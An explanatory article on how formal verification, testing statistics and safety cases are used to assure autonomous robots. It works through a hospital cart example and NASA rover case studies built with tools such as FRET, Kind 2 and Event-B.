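# Formal verification and assurance cases for autonomous robots

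## Autonomous robots, formal verification and assurance cases

An autonomous robot is a physical machine whose software chooses actions without a person directing each one. Examples include driverless taxis, drones that inspect mines, carts that carry linen around hospitals, and spacecraft arms that catch debris. These machines work near people or expensive equipment, so a wrong choice can injure someone or destroy something.

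Formal verification is mathematical proof, or exhaustive automatic checking, that a model or program satisfies a precisely stated property. It is one of the formal methods, a family of mathematically based techniques for describing and checking software. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. An assurance case for acceptable safety is usually called a safety case. The developer uses the assurance case to explain why the evidence, which can include proofs, tests and other records, justifies putting the robot to work.

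### From sensors to motors

A robot's software is usually a chain of programs that pass messages to one another. On the hospital cart, a laser scanner measures the distance to nearby surfaces, a camera captures images, and counters record how far the wheels have turned. Perception software turns these readings into a description of the surroundings, such as a wall on the left and a person two metres ahead. Localisation software compares the readings with a stored map to estimate where the cart is. A planner then picks the next task and a route, and a controller turns the route into wheel speeds, correcting them many times a second as the measured speed drifts from the target. The process repeats with new readings as the cart moves.

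Engineers write some of these parts as explicit rules ("if the battery is below 20%, go back to the charger"), in ordinary code or in languages designed for logical reasoning. This is symbolic AI, and a person can read the rules and work out what follows from them. They train other parts on data, typically as neural networks, because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels make up a person. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2020) describes the typical combination as a symbolic planner with learned vision. The low-level controller is often neither symbolic nor learned. It uses differential equations that describe how the machine moves, and control engineers have well-established ways to check it.

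The division matters because rules are much easier to verify than trained networks. Luckcuck advises confining learning to the functions that need it, and arranging the rest of the software so that a learned component's mistake cannot spread to the whole robot's behaviour. On the cart, that could mean a short rule-based program between the planner and the motors that can always command a stop. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop of 30 specialists, describes the choice as a compromise, since learned methods usually scale better to complicated problems. Some newer driving systems use a single neural network to turn camera images into steering commands, which leaves no separate planner to inspect. Verifying neural networks is a separate research field.

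### What testing can establish

Every developer checks whether a robot is safe by running it and counting the accidents. This finds faults, but it is slow to set up and, in the early stages, dangerous for people near the robot, so much of the testing happens in simulation. Even crude simulation can be surprisingly effective. Luckcuck cites a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues in which a low-fidelity simulator reproduced all but one of the 33 bugs found in a robot's field test. Because those bugs were already known, the result doesn't show how many remained undiscovered.

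A deeper limit is statistical, and a few lines of algebra are enough to derive it. Suppose a robot goes through $n$ independent trials, each with the same unknown probability $p$ of failure. The probability that all of them succeed is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

Now suppose that all of them did succeed. Large values of $p$ make such a clean record unlikely, and the conventional place to draw the line is the value of $p$ at which it would occur only 5% of the time:

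$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -2.996.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$, which leaves

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After $n$ trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were any higher, $n$ trials would pass without a failure less than one time in twenty. Drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes. If none of 1,500 patients suffers a given side effect, the rate is probably below 1 in 500, and the trial cannot support a stronger claim.

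In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied this arithmetic to cars, with each mile as one trial. Crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Three divided by $1.09\times10^{-8}$ is about 275 million, so a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death before its developer could claim, at 95% confidence, to match that rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the fleet's own death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which at the 2013 rate would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years.

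The limit applies to rare events. For more common kinds of crash, driving has already provided enough evidence to settle how the cars compare with human drivers. Human drivers' crashes cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so by the same rule fewer than four million injury-free miles would be enough for injuries. Fleets have also grown a great deal since 2016. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside study from IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, found that the cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind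 people normally report to the police.

Waymo's 271 million miles are too few to show that its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. The requirement of 275 million miles applies only if there have been no fatal crashes. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) counted three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars by late August 2026, with the Waymo not considered at fault in any of them. In two, human drivers ran into the back of empty Waymo cars. In the third, a car struck a pedestrian and threw him against a Waymo. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) places that death in Dallas in August, after the cut-off for the mileage figure, which leaves two fatal collisions by June. Allowing for two failures, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 6.3, and the requirement rises to roughly 580 million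 miles. These deaths are counted because the human rate of 1.09 includes every road death, whoever caused it, and excluding blameless ones on only one side would bias the comparison. The national rate also includes motorcycles and freeways, so it is only a rough yardstick for city taxis. Waymo itself does not report fatal crashes as a separate category, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

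The derivation also assumed that $p$ is constant across trials. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Strigini, 2025), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, defends the RAND argument and spells out that this requires both the system and the way people use it to stay the same. But robot software changes constantly. Waymo's total pools many releases, which is common practice in car safety research and a fair way to measure the service's overall effect. It doesn't establish that next month's release is safe, and for that the company relies on checks before release and on a safety case.

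Most robots have less opportunity than robotaxis to build up evidence of safety from operating hours. A nuclear plant may own one inspection robot, and a hospital a few carts. These robots will never accumulate millions of hours, and someone has to decide whether to switch them on when they have none.

### Model checking, theorem proving and runtime monitoring

Formal work starts with a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do and must never do. Verification means checking that the product meets its specification, and validation means checking that the specification describes the right product. Luckcuck quotes the software engineer Barry Boehm, who phrased the two questions as "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" Formal methods mostly help with verification, so even a flawless proof will not cover a danger that the specification leaves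 out.

Model checking is the most automated of the common techniques. An engineer describes the robot as a set of states (say, "docked, battery low, nobody near") and a set of permitted steps between them. A tool called a model checker starts from the initial states and follows every permitted step until it finds no new states, testing the property at each one. If the property fails, the tool prints the sequence of steps that led to the failure, called a counterexample, which the engineer can replay. If the search finishes without a failure, the property holds in the whole model, including for combinations of events that testers might not think to try.

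Verification is difficult because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, a problem called state explosion. A model with 20 on/off variables has up to about a million states, one with 40 has up to about a trillion, and real robot software has far more than 40 variables. Engineers reduce the number of states by abstraction, for example by replacing an exact distance with "near" or "far", but each abstraction has to keep whatever detail the property being checked depends on.

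Theorem proving avoids enumerating states, so it can cover infinitely many of them, such as every real-valued speed and position. The engineer states the property as a theorem about the program and derives it by logical steps, while a computer checks that each step follows. Often the core of the proof is an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every possible step preserves, so it always holds. Farrell and colleagues mention theorem proving as a way to reason precisely about low-level control, which combines continuous motion with on/off decisions. The method is laborious because finding the right invariant traditionally takes a specialist, and a failed attempt may leave the specialist unsure whether the property is false or the proof is incomplete.

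A runtime monitor is a small program that receives events from a robot as it runs and checks them against a formal property. One project in the workshop report used a simulated warehouse from a robotics competition organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The monitor checked the distance between a robot hanging from a gantry and a human operator against limits drawn from standards for collaborative robots. A monitor needs no model of the surroundings, because the real surroundings (or in this case the simulator) supply the events, and it works even with software that nobody can analyse in advance. However, it checks only the current run, and it can detect that the robot is too close to the operator only after this has happened.

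Many specifications take the form of a contract, whichever technique the engineer picks. A contract states what a component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees when those assumptions hold.

### A cart that stops one step late

The hospital cart can illustrate these techniques. It must stand still whenever a person is near. Its software runs ten steps a second, and at each step a sensor reports whether anybody is near. The programmer has made the common mistake of having the controller set the speed from the previous step's reading before it stores the new one. In the model, the speed is simplified to 1 (moving) or 0 (stopped).

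Engineers write properties like this in temporal logic, which adds operators about time to ordinary logic. In linear temporal logic, a widely used version, $G$ means "at every step from now on", $F$ means "at some step, now or later", and $X$ means "at the next step". The requirement becomes

$$G(\mathit{near} \rightarrow \mathit{speed}=0).$$

In words: at every step, if a person is near, the speed is zero.

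The stored reading fixes the speed, so a state consists of two facts: whether a person is near now, and what the stored reading is. That makes four states. People come and go as they please, so the model allows "near" to take either value at the next step. The checker starts with an empty corridor and finds a violation after a single step:

| Step | Person near now? | Stored reading | Speed | Property |
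|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | nobody near | 1 | holds |
| 1 | yes | nobody near | 1 | **fails** |

At step 2 the stored reading would update and the cart would stop. The cart would seem to work to a tester who walked in front of it, because a tenth-of-a-second delay in stopping is too short to notice by eye.

Swapping the two lines of code fixes this, because the controller then reads the sensor first and sets the speed from the fresh value. The checker now finds no reachable state with a person near and a speed of 1, so the property holds.

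It holds in the model, that is. A real sensor takes time to process, and real wheels take time to stop, so no physical cart can react to the present instant. A more honest repair keeps the delay and has the cart stop earlier. Give the sensor a second, wider zone and call a person inside it *close*. The controller now stops whenever the stored reading shows somebody close. This works under an assumption:

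$$G(X\,\mathit{near} \rightarrow \mathit{close}).$$

In other words, nobody is near at the next step unless they are already close at this one. The proof starts at step 0, when nobody is near. If a person is near at any later step, then by the assumption that person was close one step earlier, so the controller stored that reading and now sets the speed to zero. The property therefore holds at every step of every run, however long, and the proof doesn't require listing the states. This is a small example of theorem proving, and its result is a contract: if people approach through the outer zone, the cart will be stationary when they are near.

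The assumption still has to be made true, and no proof can do that. Suppose people walk at 1.6 metres a second and the cart needs half a second to brake. In the worst case, somebody crosses the outer line just after a reading. The next reading comes 0.1 seconds later, the controller takes another 0.1 seconds to use it, and braking takes 0.5 seconds. In those 0.7 seconds the person covers 1.12 metres, so the outer zone must extend at least that much further than the inner one, plus whatever distance the cart rolls in the meantime. A running child breaks the assumption, and so does a nurse who steps out of a doorway already inside the inner zone. This is the reality gap, the difference between the verified model and the actual robot and its surroundings. A runtime monitor can at least reveal the gap here by recording every person who appears in the inner zone without first appearing in the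 outer one.

Validation raises different doubts about the same cart. If the cart has a lifting arm, the property allows the arm to swing freely while the wheels are still. It also allows the cart never to move at all. To rule out a cart that never moves, the specification needs a second property, such as $G(\mathit{request} \rightarrow F\,\mathit{delivered})$, which means that every request for linen eventually leads to a delivery.

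### Assurance cases

By now there is a proof about a controller, a calculation about walking speed and, presumably, some brake tests. None of these is the statement a hospital wants, which is that the cart is safe enough to use in its corridors. An assurance case connects the two. Engineers often draw it in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language with six basic elements:

- A *goal* is a claim that the developer wants to establish.
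- A *strategy* explains how a goal breaks down into smaller goals.
- A *solution* is an item of evidence, such as a test report or a proof.
- *Context* fixes the setting or the meaning of terms.
- An *assumption* is a statement the argument relies on without proving it.
- A *justification* gives the reason for a choice, for instance why a strategy is adequate.

Arrows show which goals, strategies and solutions support which claims, and a second kind of arrow attaches context, assumptions and justifications. A fragment for the cart needs four boxes:

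| Box | Text |
|---|---|
| Goal | The cart's wheels are stationary whenever a person is within 1 metre. |
| Context | Level corridors of one hospital; loads up to 100 kg; software release 4.2. |
| Assumption | Nobody comes within 1 metre without first spending at least 0.7 seconds in the outer zone. |
| Solution | Computer-checked proof that the controller in release 4.2 satisfies $G(\mathit{near} \rightarrow \mathit{speed}=0)$, given the assumption. |

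This layout shows a gap in the argument, because the goal is about wheels and people but the solution is only about a controller and a variable called *near*. A reviewer should ask what happens if the sensor misses somebody kneeling on the floor. The developer then has to add a strategy, "argue separately about the sensor, the controller and the brakes", with a goal for each, and a justification that nothing else lies between a person's arrival and the cart's stop. The proof supports the controller goal, and sensor trials and brake tests support the other two.

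An assurance case does not have to contain a proof. ASUMI, another project in the workshop report, concerned drones that inspect underground mines, where there is no GPS and a collision could at worst lead to a fire or an explosion. The central safety function was an autonomous return, in which the drone retraces its path and lands if the signal fails. The project used hazard analysis, laboratory experiments and simulation, but no model checking or theorem proving.

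Safety cases came out of heavy industry. British nuclear operators had long been required to justify the safety of their plants to an inspectorate. The practice spread after July 1988, when the Piper Alpha oil platform burned in the North Sea and 167 men died. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended in 1990 that every offshore operator submit a safety case to the regulator, and regulations made this a legal duty in 1992. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s because reviewers found long prose arguments hard to follow.

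A safety case requires the people who know a robot's design best to name its hazards, explain why the risk is acceptable and state their assumptions. A checklist is easy to inspect and treats every applicant alike, but somebody has to write it beforehand from experience of how such machines fail, and that experience does not exist yet for a new kind of robot. A developer can also tick every item and still miss a hazard peculiar to its own design. Regulators can ask for both a safety case for the robot as a whole and compliance with standards for its batteries and brakes. The weakness of a safety case is that its author wants the argument to succeed, which critics have stressed.

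### Reasons for and against formal methods

The most widely used benefit of formal methods may be that writing a requirement in logic forces people to decide what it means. "The cart stops when somebody is near" leaves open how near, how soon and for how long, so two engineers can read it differently without noticing. Luckcuck reports that in a survey of industrial projects, formalising requirements was the most frequent use of formal methods, ahead of any kind of proof. Engineers don't have to write the logic by hand, because the requirements tool FRET translates restricted English sentences into temporal logic.

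Unlike a test, which covers one behaviour, a completed model check covers every behaviour in the model. It can also find faults early. A four-state model reveals the cart's one-step delay before anybody has bought a motor, when the fault can be fixed by swapping two lines. Developers can also give the result to a regulator as evidence. Aviation has had an established route for this since 2012, when the software standard DO-178C gained a supplement on formal methods, DO-333. In other sectors, conversations with regulators were only just beginning in 2021, according to an article by Luckcuck and Farrell for the European research project VALU3S.

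The strength of the case for proof depends on what proof is compared with. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, a survey of the research literature, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) argue that testing and simulation alone are not enough to show that such robots are correct or to certify them. The statistics above support this view where failures are rare and severe, but do not show that proof alone would be enough. The researchers recommend combining methods, as one team did in studying a robot that hands table legs to a human co-worker. The robot should release the leg only if the person's gaze, hand position and grip pressure are right. The team checked this with formal verification, simulation and the physical robot, using results from one method to correct the models and requirements of another.

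The objections to formal verification are mostly practical. Luckcuck and Farrell, who advocate it, concede that it takes time and skill, needs a clear specification, and is no "silver bullet". Many projects lack a clear specification, especially for perception. State explosion limits the size of the system a tool can check, and learned components are hard to analyse. A team that has already built its robot may find that the software does not divide into pieces small enough to model. Another worry is that proving properties of a model takes a lot of effort and draws attention away from the robot itself. Luckcuck replies that choosing the right level of abstraction takes about as much skill as designing good tests or simulations. That is plausible, but most robotics engineers would also have to learn the notation and tools from scratch.

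Some of the resistance to formal methods is older than the current tools. In 1990 the computer scientist Anthony Hall published a list of seven myths about formal methods, and a second list of seven followed in 1995. The myths include exaggerated benefits, such as guaranteeing perfect software, and exaggerated drawbacks, such as always raising costs. Luckcuck and Farrell report that people still use points from these papers to argue against adoption.

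There is little evidence of how widely robot builders use formal methods today, and what there is suggests that use is far from routine. Many of the case studies in the 2019 survey's table of tools are robot football, foraging swarms and similar research problems. The workshop report of June 2026 describes eleven robotics projects, eight of which use some kind of formal technique, counting runtime monitoring. That share can't be generalised to industry, because the workshop's organisers came from the research communities that develop these techniques. Farrell and colleagues write that some of the problems engineers face already have solutions that are well known in academia but have not become regular practice, and that the main workshop series on formal methods for autonomous systems often lacks detailed case studies of industrial size.

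## An indoor inspection rover: from hazards to an assurance case

*Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance* (Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues, 2021) develops a safety case for a small rover, starting from a list of hazards. The rover explores a square indoor floor of known size, looking for places that are hotter than they should be, called heat points. It drives to each of them while avoiding obstacles, and returns to a charger when its battery runs low. The researchers, from NASA's Ames Research Center and universities in Britain and Ireland, invented the rover for the study and put it indoors to keep the surroundings predictable. They never implemented the whole rover, so their proofs are about models.

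Four specialists in formal methods did the work: one each in safety, requirements, the modelling tools and robot verification. The robot verification expert also supplied the knowledge of rovers. The team described and modelled the rover, listed its hazards, chose mitigations, revised the design, formalised and verified the requirements, and built the safety case, returning to earlier steps where necessary.

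### The first design

The team modeled the rover in Simulink, an engineering tool that represents a system as connected blocks. A vision block detects obstacles and an infrared block finds the heat points. A goal agent picks the hottest point as the next destination, or the charger if the battery is low. A planner works out routes that avoid the obstacles, and a plan agent selects the shortest. An interface turns that route into instructions for the hardware, signals when the rover has arrived, and receives the battery level from a battery monitor.

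For some of these blocks, the model specified only the inputs, the outputs and the behavior they had to guarantee, leaving the program for later. That is enough for some kinds of proof, so the team could start verifying before there was much to run.

### Twenty-five hazards and a bow tie

The safety expert then examined the design with failure modes and effects analysis, an old method in which an analyst takes each function in turn, asks how it could fail, and traces the effects. The expert recorded the results in AdvoCATE, a NASA toolset for building assurance cases. Denney and Pai report in *Tool support for assurance case development* that they and their colleagues have also used AdvoCATE in real projects with unmanned aircraft. The analysis identified 25 hazards. The two top-level hazards are losing the rover and finishing the inspection before the rover has visited every heat point.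 Others include running out of battery and hitting an obstacle, either of which can cause the loss of the rover.

AdvoCATE uses this log to draw a bow-tie diagram for each hazard. The hazard sits in the middle, with its causes fanning out to the left and its consequences to the right. The analyst places barriers between the causes and the hazard to prevent it, and between the hazard and its consequences to limit the damage if it occurs.

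For the battery, the team planned three measures against the causes:

- The charger stays in a position the rover knows in advance, so the rover can work out at any point whether it has enough charge to get there.
- If the battery drains faster than the design assumes, the rover abandons its task and returns to the charger.
- The team formally analyses the navigation system and the battery controller.

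The formal analysis is an unusual barrier because nothing on the rover carries it out. It lowers the chance that a design error will drain the battery, but it does not protect against a worn-out cell. The team also added a recovery barrier on the right of the diagram, in case the battery runs out anyway.

The hazards led to three requirements for the whole system:

- **R1:** The rover shall not run out of battery.
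- **R2:** It must never hit an obstacle.
- **R3:** It must get to every reachable heat point.

The team broke these down into more detailed "child" requirements for individual components, which brought the total to 28.

Some mitigations changed the design. The planning software now computes two routes for every trip, one to the destination and one from there to the charger, and the interface compares the battery level with both routes. If the charge is too low, the interface raises a *recharge* flag, the rover stays where it is, and the goal agent makes the charger the next destination. The team also added a map validator, which checks that the start, the charger, the obstacles and the heat points all occupy different cells, and that the vision system's estimate of the starting position matches the known position.

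### One requirement in four notations

FRET, the NASA tool that translates restricted English into temporal logic, accepts sentences with up to six fields: scope (the mode of operation in which the requirement applies), condition, component, the word "shall", timing and response. Only the component, "shall" and the response are compulsory. The requirements expert and the robotics expert wrote each sentence by hand, and the tools produced the rest:

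| Form | R1 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary English | The rover shall not run out of battery. |
| FRET's restricted English | Navigation shall always satisfy battery > 0 |
| Temporal logic | $H(\mathit{battery} > 0)$ |
| Contract for the model checker | guarantee (battery > 0) |

The operator $H$, for "historically", means "at every step up to now", whereas the $G$ in the hospital cart example means "at every step from now on". Checking $H(\mathit{battery}>0)$ at every step of a run is equivalent to checking $G(\mathit{battery}>0)$ at the start. The team needed $H$ because the model checker works on programs in Lustre, a language for software that runs in regular steps, and the tools for Lustre accept only formulas about the past.

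R1 is about as simple as a requirement can be. One of its children is less so. In English, it requires the rover to make the charger its next destination "whenever the recharge flag is set to true". The team's FRET version is "if recharge GRA shall immediately satisfy goal = chargePosition", where GRA is the goal agent, and FRET turns this into

$$H\big((\mathit{recharge} \wedge (Y\,\neg \mathit{recharge} \vee \mathit{FTP})) \rightarrow \mathit{goal}=\mathit{chargePosition}\big).$$

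$Y$ means "at the previous step", and $\mathit{FTP}$ is true only at the first step of the run. So the formula applies only when the flag changes from false to true, or if it is true at the first step. If the flag stays true for a second step, the formula no longer constrains the goal. The English sentence could mean this, or it could mean that the charger must remain the goal for as long as the flag is true, and a reader might not notice the ambiguity.

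Mavridou's NASA tutorial, *Capturing and Analyzing Requirements with FRET*, shows a similar mistake. An aircraft's autopilot has a mode for holding the roll angle. If the angle exceeds 30 degrees when that mode starts, the autopilot should set its target to 30. A first attempt at the requirement uses the timing word "always", which would fix the target at 30 for the rest of the flight. The corrected version applies the rule only at the moment the mode starts. FRET displays a diagram and a plain explanation of each formula so that engineers can catch such errors, and the rover team found these explanations essential. They wrote that even seemingly straightforward requirements raised many questions about their precise meaning.

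FRET could not express seven of the 28 requirements because they needed quantifiers, the logical phrases "for all" and "there exists". For example, the rule that the current goal must be the hottest heat point not yet visited compares the goal with every other heat point. The team put placeholder variables in the FRET sentences and filled in the quantifiers in the generated contracts. This added some manual editing to a step that is otherwise automatic.

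### Proving that the battery lasts

The proof of R1 is compositional, which means that the model checker assumes each component satisfies its contract and checks that these contracts together imply the contract of the whole system. That each component does satisfy its contract has to be shown separately. The model checker therefore never has to analyse the inner workings of every component at once. CoCoSim, another NASA tool, translated the Simulink model and its contracts into Lustre, and the model checker Kind 2 then checked them.

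For R1, Kind 2 had to look at only two components, the interface and the battery monitor, and it finished in under 20 seconds. A simplified version of the reasoning shows why two are enough. Suppose every move costs one unit of charge. Let $b$ be the charge before a trip, $d$ the number of moves to the destination, and $c$ the number of moves from there to the charger. The interface lets the rover set off only if

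$$b > d + c.$$

The charge falls by one at each move and is lowest on arrival, when it equals $b-d$. From the condition above,

$$b-d > c \geq 0,$$

so the charge is positive throughout the trip. If the condition fails, the rover stays put and, in this simplified world, uses no charge at all. Either way R1 holds, whatever the floor looks like and whichever destination the goal agent has picked. The strict inequality is important. With $b \geq d+c$ the rover could roll up to the charger with exactly zero units left, and a model checker would return that trip as a counterexample.

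The same line of algebra also shows that the rover arrives with more than $c$ units, so it always has enough for the trip from there to the charger. R1 does not require this. A rover that never leaves its starting position, like the hospital cart that never moves, would satisfy R1, so R3 is needed to rule that out.

The proof of R1 assumes that the interface and the battery monitor meet their contracts. Bourbouh and colleagues report component-level proofs for the goal agent and the planner, but not for these two components, so a future implementation will have to meet those contracts. A battery monitor that reads 10% too high would violate its contract, and R1 could then fail on the real rover even if the proof has no flaw. The researchers therefore limit their conclusion to the navigation system, which they say will not cause the rover to run out of battery.

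Verification also shaped the design. The team first identified each cell of the floor by a pair of coordinates, then switched to a single number because the tools handled that more easily. They made the remaining charge an output of the system so that a contract could refer to it, and they rearranged the hierarchy of blocks to suit the compositional proof. Such changes are much easier to make during design than after the robot is finished.

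### Sixteen cells take nine hours

R3 was far harder. Whether the rover visits every reachable heat point depends on the whole floor and on a loop in which the goal agent repeatedly picks a destination and the interface reports the result. The contracts also contain quantifiers and arrays (lists with an entry for each cell). Kind 2 therefore had to follow the loop through many rounds, which it could do only for a grid of a fixed size.

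If each cell can be empty, an obstacle, an unvisited heat point or a visited one, and the rover can stand on any cell, then a grid of $n$ cells has up to $n \times 4^n$ states, before counting temperatures or battery levels. The table lists this rough count beside the running times that Bourbouh and colleagues printed on a poster about the study, except for the entry "minutes", which comes from their paper.

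| Grid | Rough number of states | Time for R1 | Time for R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 2.4 million | 0.487 seconds | minutes |
| 4 × 4 | 69 billion | 2.395 seconds | 9.08 hours |
| 5 × 5 | 28 million billion | 4.298 seconds | unfinished after more than 2 days |

The poster gives 0.487 seconds for R3 on the smallest grid, exactly the figure for R1, which may be a copying error. Kind 2 reasons with formulas that cover many states at once, so its running time need not grow in step with the number of states. But the times follow the pattern expected from state explosion. From the smallest grid to the largest, the time for R1 rises by only about four seconds, while checking R3 takes minutes at 9 cells and hours at 16, and does not finish at 25.

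A proof for 16 cells is still useful because many design errors would show up on a floor that small, but others would not. On a 4 by 4 grid without obstacles, no heat point is more than six moves from the charger. On a large floor, one could be so far away that a full battery would not cover the round trip. The interface would then reject the journey every time, and R3 would fail unless the definition of "reachable" excluded such points. Checking small grids with ample battery capacity would not reveal this problem.

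### Obstacles, and a proof for floors of any size

The team could not prove R2, the requirement about collisions, for the whole system. R2 involves both the planner and the vision component, and the vision component had no model in CoCoSim. Without a model or a contract for vision, the team could not derive that the rover notices the obstacles in front of it. This gap is typical of robots, because a contract such as "detects every obstacle" is easy to write but very hard to justify for a camera.

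What they could prove concerns the planner. They modelled it in Event-B, a notation built on set theory, in which an engineer describes the possible events in a system and proves that each of them preserves certain invariants. One of R2's children states that a calculated route shall not include a location with an obstacle. In Event-B this becomes

$$\forall p,x:\ (p\in \mathit{PlanSet} \wedge x\in p) \rightarrow x\notin \mathit{Obs}.$$

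This means that no cell $x$ on any planned route $p$ is in the set of obstacles.

A proof of such a statement can be very short. Suppose that the set of routes starts empty, and that the only event that changes it adds a new route after checking that none of the route's cells is an obstacle. The statement holds at the start because there are no routes to violate it. After the event, any route in the set is either an old one, which already satisfied the statement, or the new one, which has just passed the check. So the statement always holds. This argument doesn't depend on the size of the grid or the positions of the obstacles. Theorem proving avoids state explosion because it treats "the set of obstacles" as one symbol, while the model checker has to deal with each possible arrangement of them. The team's Event-B model likewise left the contents of these sets open. Its proof software handled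 most of the steps automatically, and the researchers described the rest as relatively straightforward.

The model has its own simplifications. It represents a route as a set of cells. Because a set has no order, the team had to define which cells are adjacent to ensure that each set could be laid out as a path. The team also wrote the model by hand, and it describes a simple generic planner rather than the software of an actual one.

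A later paper, *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025), reviews four projects, including the rover, and lists where each requirement ended up. Of the six requirements in the rover's Event-B model, four became axioms, which Event-B treats as assumptions, and two became invariants, which must be proved. The two proved requirements concern obstacles and taking the shortest route. Since a requirement can be encoded in the formal model without being proved, a reader of an assurance case should check which of the two a piece of evidence shows.

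The same paper points out that FRET's links between parent and child requirements are informal. An engineer can file any requirement under any other, and FRET does not check that the children together imply the parent. The compositional proof supplied that check for R1, and for R3 on small grids, but nothing supplied it for R2. To derive R2 from the planner's proof, someone would still have to show that the vision system finds the obstacles, the rover follows its route, and its calculated position is correct. The last is one of the 28 requirements, and the team concluded that only physical testing could establish it.

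### From a proof to a safety claim

AdvoCATE generates the skeleton of the safety case from the hazard log, the mitigations, the formalised requirements and the evidence. For the battery hazard, the argument has two branches, one covering the causes of the hazard and the other covering the requirements that address it. R1 is a goal in the second branch.

In principle the team could have attached Kind 2's result directly beneath R1. Instead they asked what else has to be true for that result to count, and placed four sub-claims there:

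| Sub-claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The formal requirement means the same as the English one. | Manual review of the FRET sentence; FRET's own automated checks of its translation into contracts |
| CoCoSim's results are trustworthy. | An argument that its translations and the external tools it relies on are correct |
| The different models describe the same design. | Manual review wherever no automatic comparison existed |
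| The result for R1 is valid. | The result from Kind 2, with the properties of other components and the implicit assumptions on which it depends |

Only the last row contains the proof. Manual review is the only check that the FRET sentence matches the English requirement and that the design in AdvoCATE agrees with the models in Simulink, Kind 2 and Event-B.

A more recent project shows how much can go wrong in the first row. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) formalised 146 requirements, all derived from a hazard analysis, for a robot that helps people get dressed. They spent about ten hours over ten weeks with an expert on the robot, just resolving unclear wording. "In a timely manner" became 30 seconds in one requirement, and a "high level of accuracy" in detecting collisions became a probability of at least 0.9. These numbers came from the expert's experience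 in the laboratory, and a different expert might have chosen others. Removing duplicates left 117 requirements.

The dressing project also used FRET to check whether sets of requirements were realisable, meaning that some program could satisfy every requirement in the set. The rover study does not describe such a check. Under one requirement, the robot had to confirm a command immediately if there was any ambiguity or risk, but under two others it had to use more than one channel of communication before confirming in certain conditions. The check exposed this conflict, which is easy to overlook in a list of 146 sentences. However, it timed out on some groups of requirements, and passing it does not show that the requirements are the right ones.

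Cesare Tinelli, one of the creators of Kind 2, writes in *Issues, Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools* (2015) that such tools are complex and therefore error-prone, and that they often depend on tools from third parties. Aviation regulators require developers to qualify them, which means showing that they are fit for purpose. Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues tried two ways of doing this in *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification*. The first was to produce a qualification package for Kind 2 itself. The second was to have Kind 2 write a certificate for each result, a proof detailed enough for a separate program to check. The checking program can be much simpler than the model checker, so it is easier to qualify, and a bug in Kind 2 then does little harm because a faulty certificate should fail the check. Neither approach checks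 whether Kind 2's input is right. A mistake in the translation from Simulink to Lustre would give Kind 2 the wrong problem to solve, so the rover team argued separately that the translation was correct.

The sub-claim that the models agree looks like the weakest of the four. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, note that the rover team made the Lustre and Event-B models of individual components by hand, so experts had to check that the models matched the design. This is feasible with four specialists and one small rover, but each design change requires another review, and a reviewer who has compared the same models five times may look less carefully the sixth time. Yan and colleagues respond by automating much of the work.

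The validity of the result can depend on mundane assumptions. For instance, the rover's design assumes that the navigation system and the interface run at about the same rate. If the interface ran much faster, it might act on an old route. This assumption is worth including in the argument because readers wouldn't infer it from the requirement "the rover shall not run out of battery".

The proof took 20 seconds, but combining the tools and their results took more effort. The safety and verification experts had to work closely to identify the assumptions behind each tool, which the researchers admit they did largely ad hoc. They also had to enter some results into AdvoCATE by hand. They call their safety case interim because there was no complete rover, and parts of the argument remain undeveloped.

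### Curiosity: four methods and no common argument

Some of the same researchers had already used a mixture of methods to verify another rover, a simulated version of NASA's Curiosity (Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, 2020, *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*). A team on Earth makes most of the real rover's decisions, and each message takes between 4 and 24 minutes to reach Mars or return. In the simulation, a software agent makes these decisions instead. The agent patrols a few known locations, skips any with high radiation, and keeps the arm and mast closed in strong wind. The researchers did not model the battery and assumed that it would always have enough charge.

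The team chose a method to suit each part. They model-checked the agent's actual program. They used Dafny, a program verifier, for the link between the agent and its sensors, proving among other things that the agent takes no action until the wheels, arm and mast are ready. They also model-checked the messages between the agent's commands and the hardware, confirming for example that every command to the arm eventually gets a reply. During the simulation, runtime monitors checked whether the sensor readings matched the assumptions in the Dafny model.

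The monitors connect two of these pieces, but no argument covers all of them, and Cardoso and colleagues left that for future work. For example, they proved that whenever the agent orders a move to location A, it will eventually *believe* that it is at A. Whether the rover is actually at A depends on the wheels, the messages and the estimate of its position. An assurance case would need a separate goal, with its own evidence, to show that the rover reaches A.

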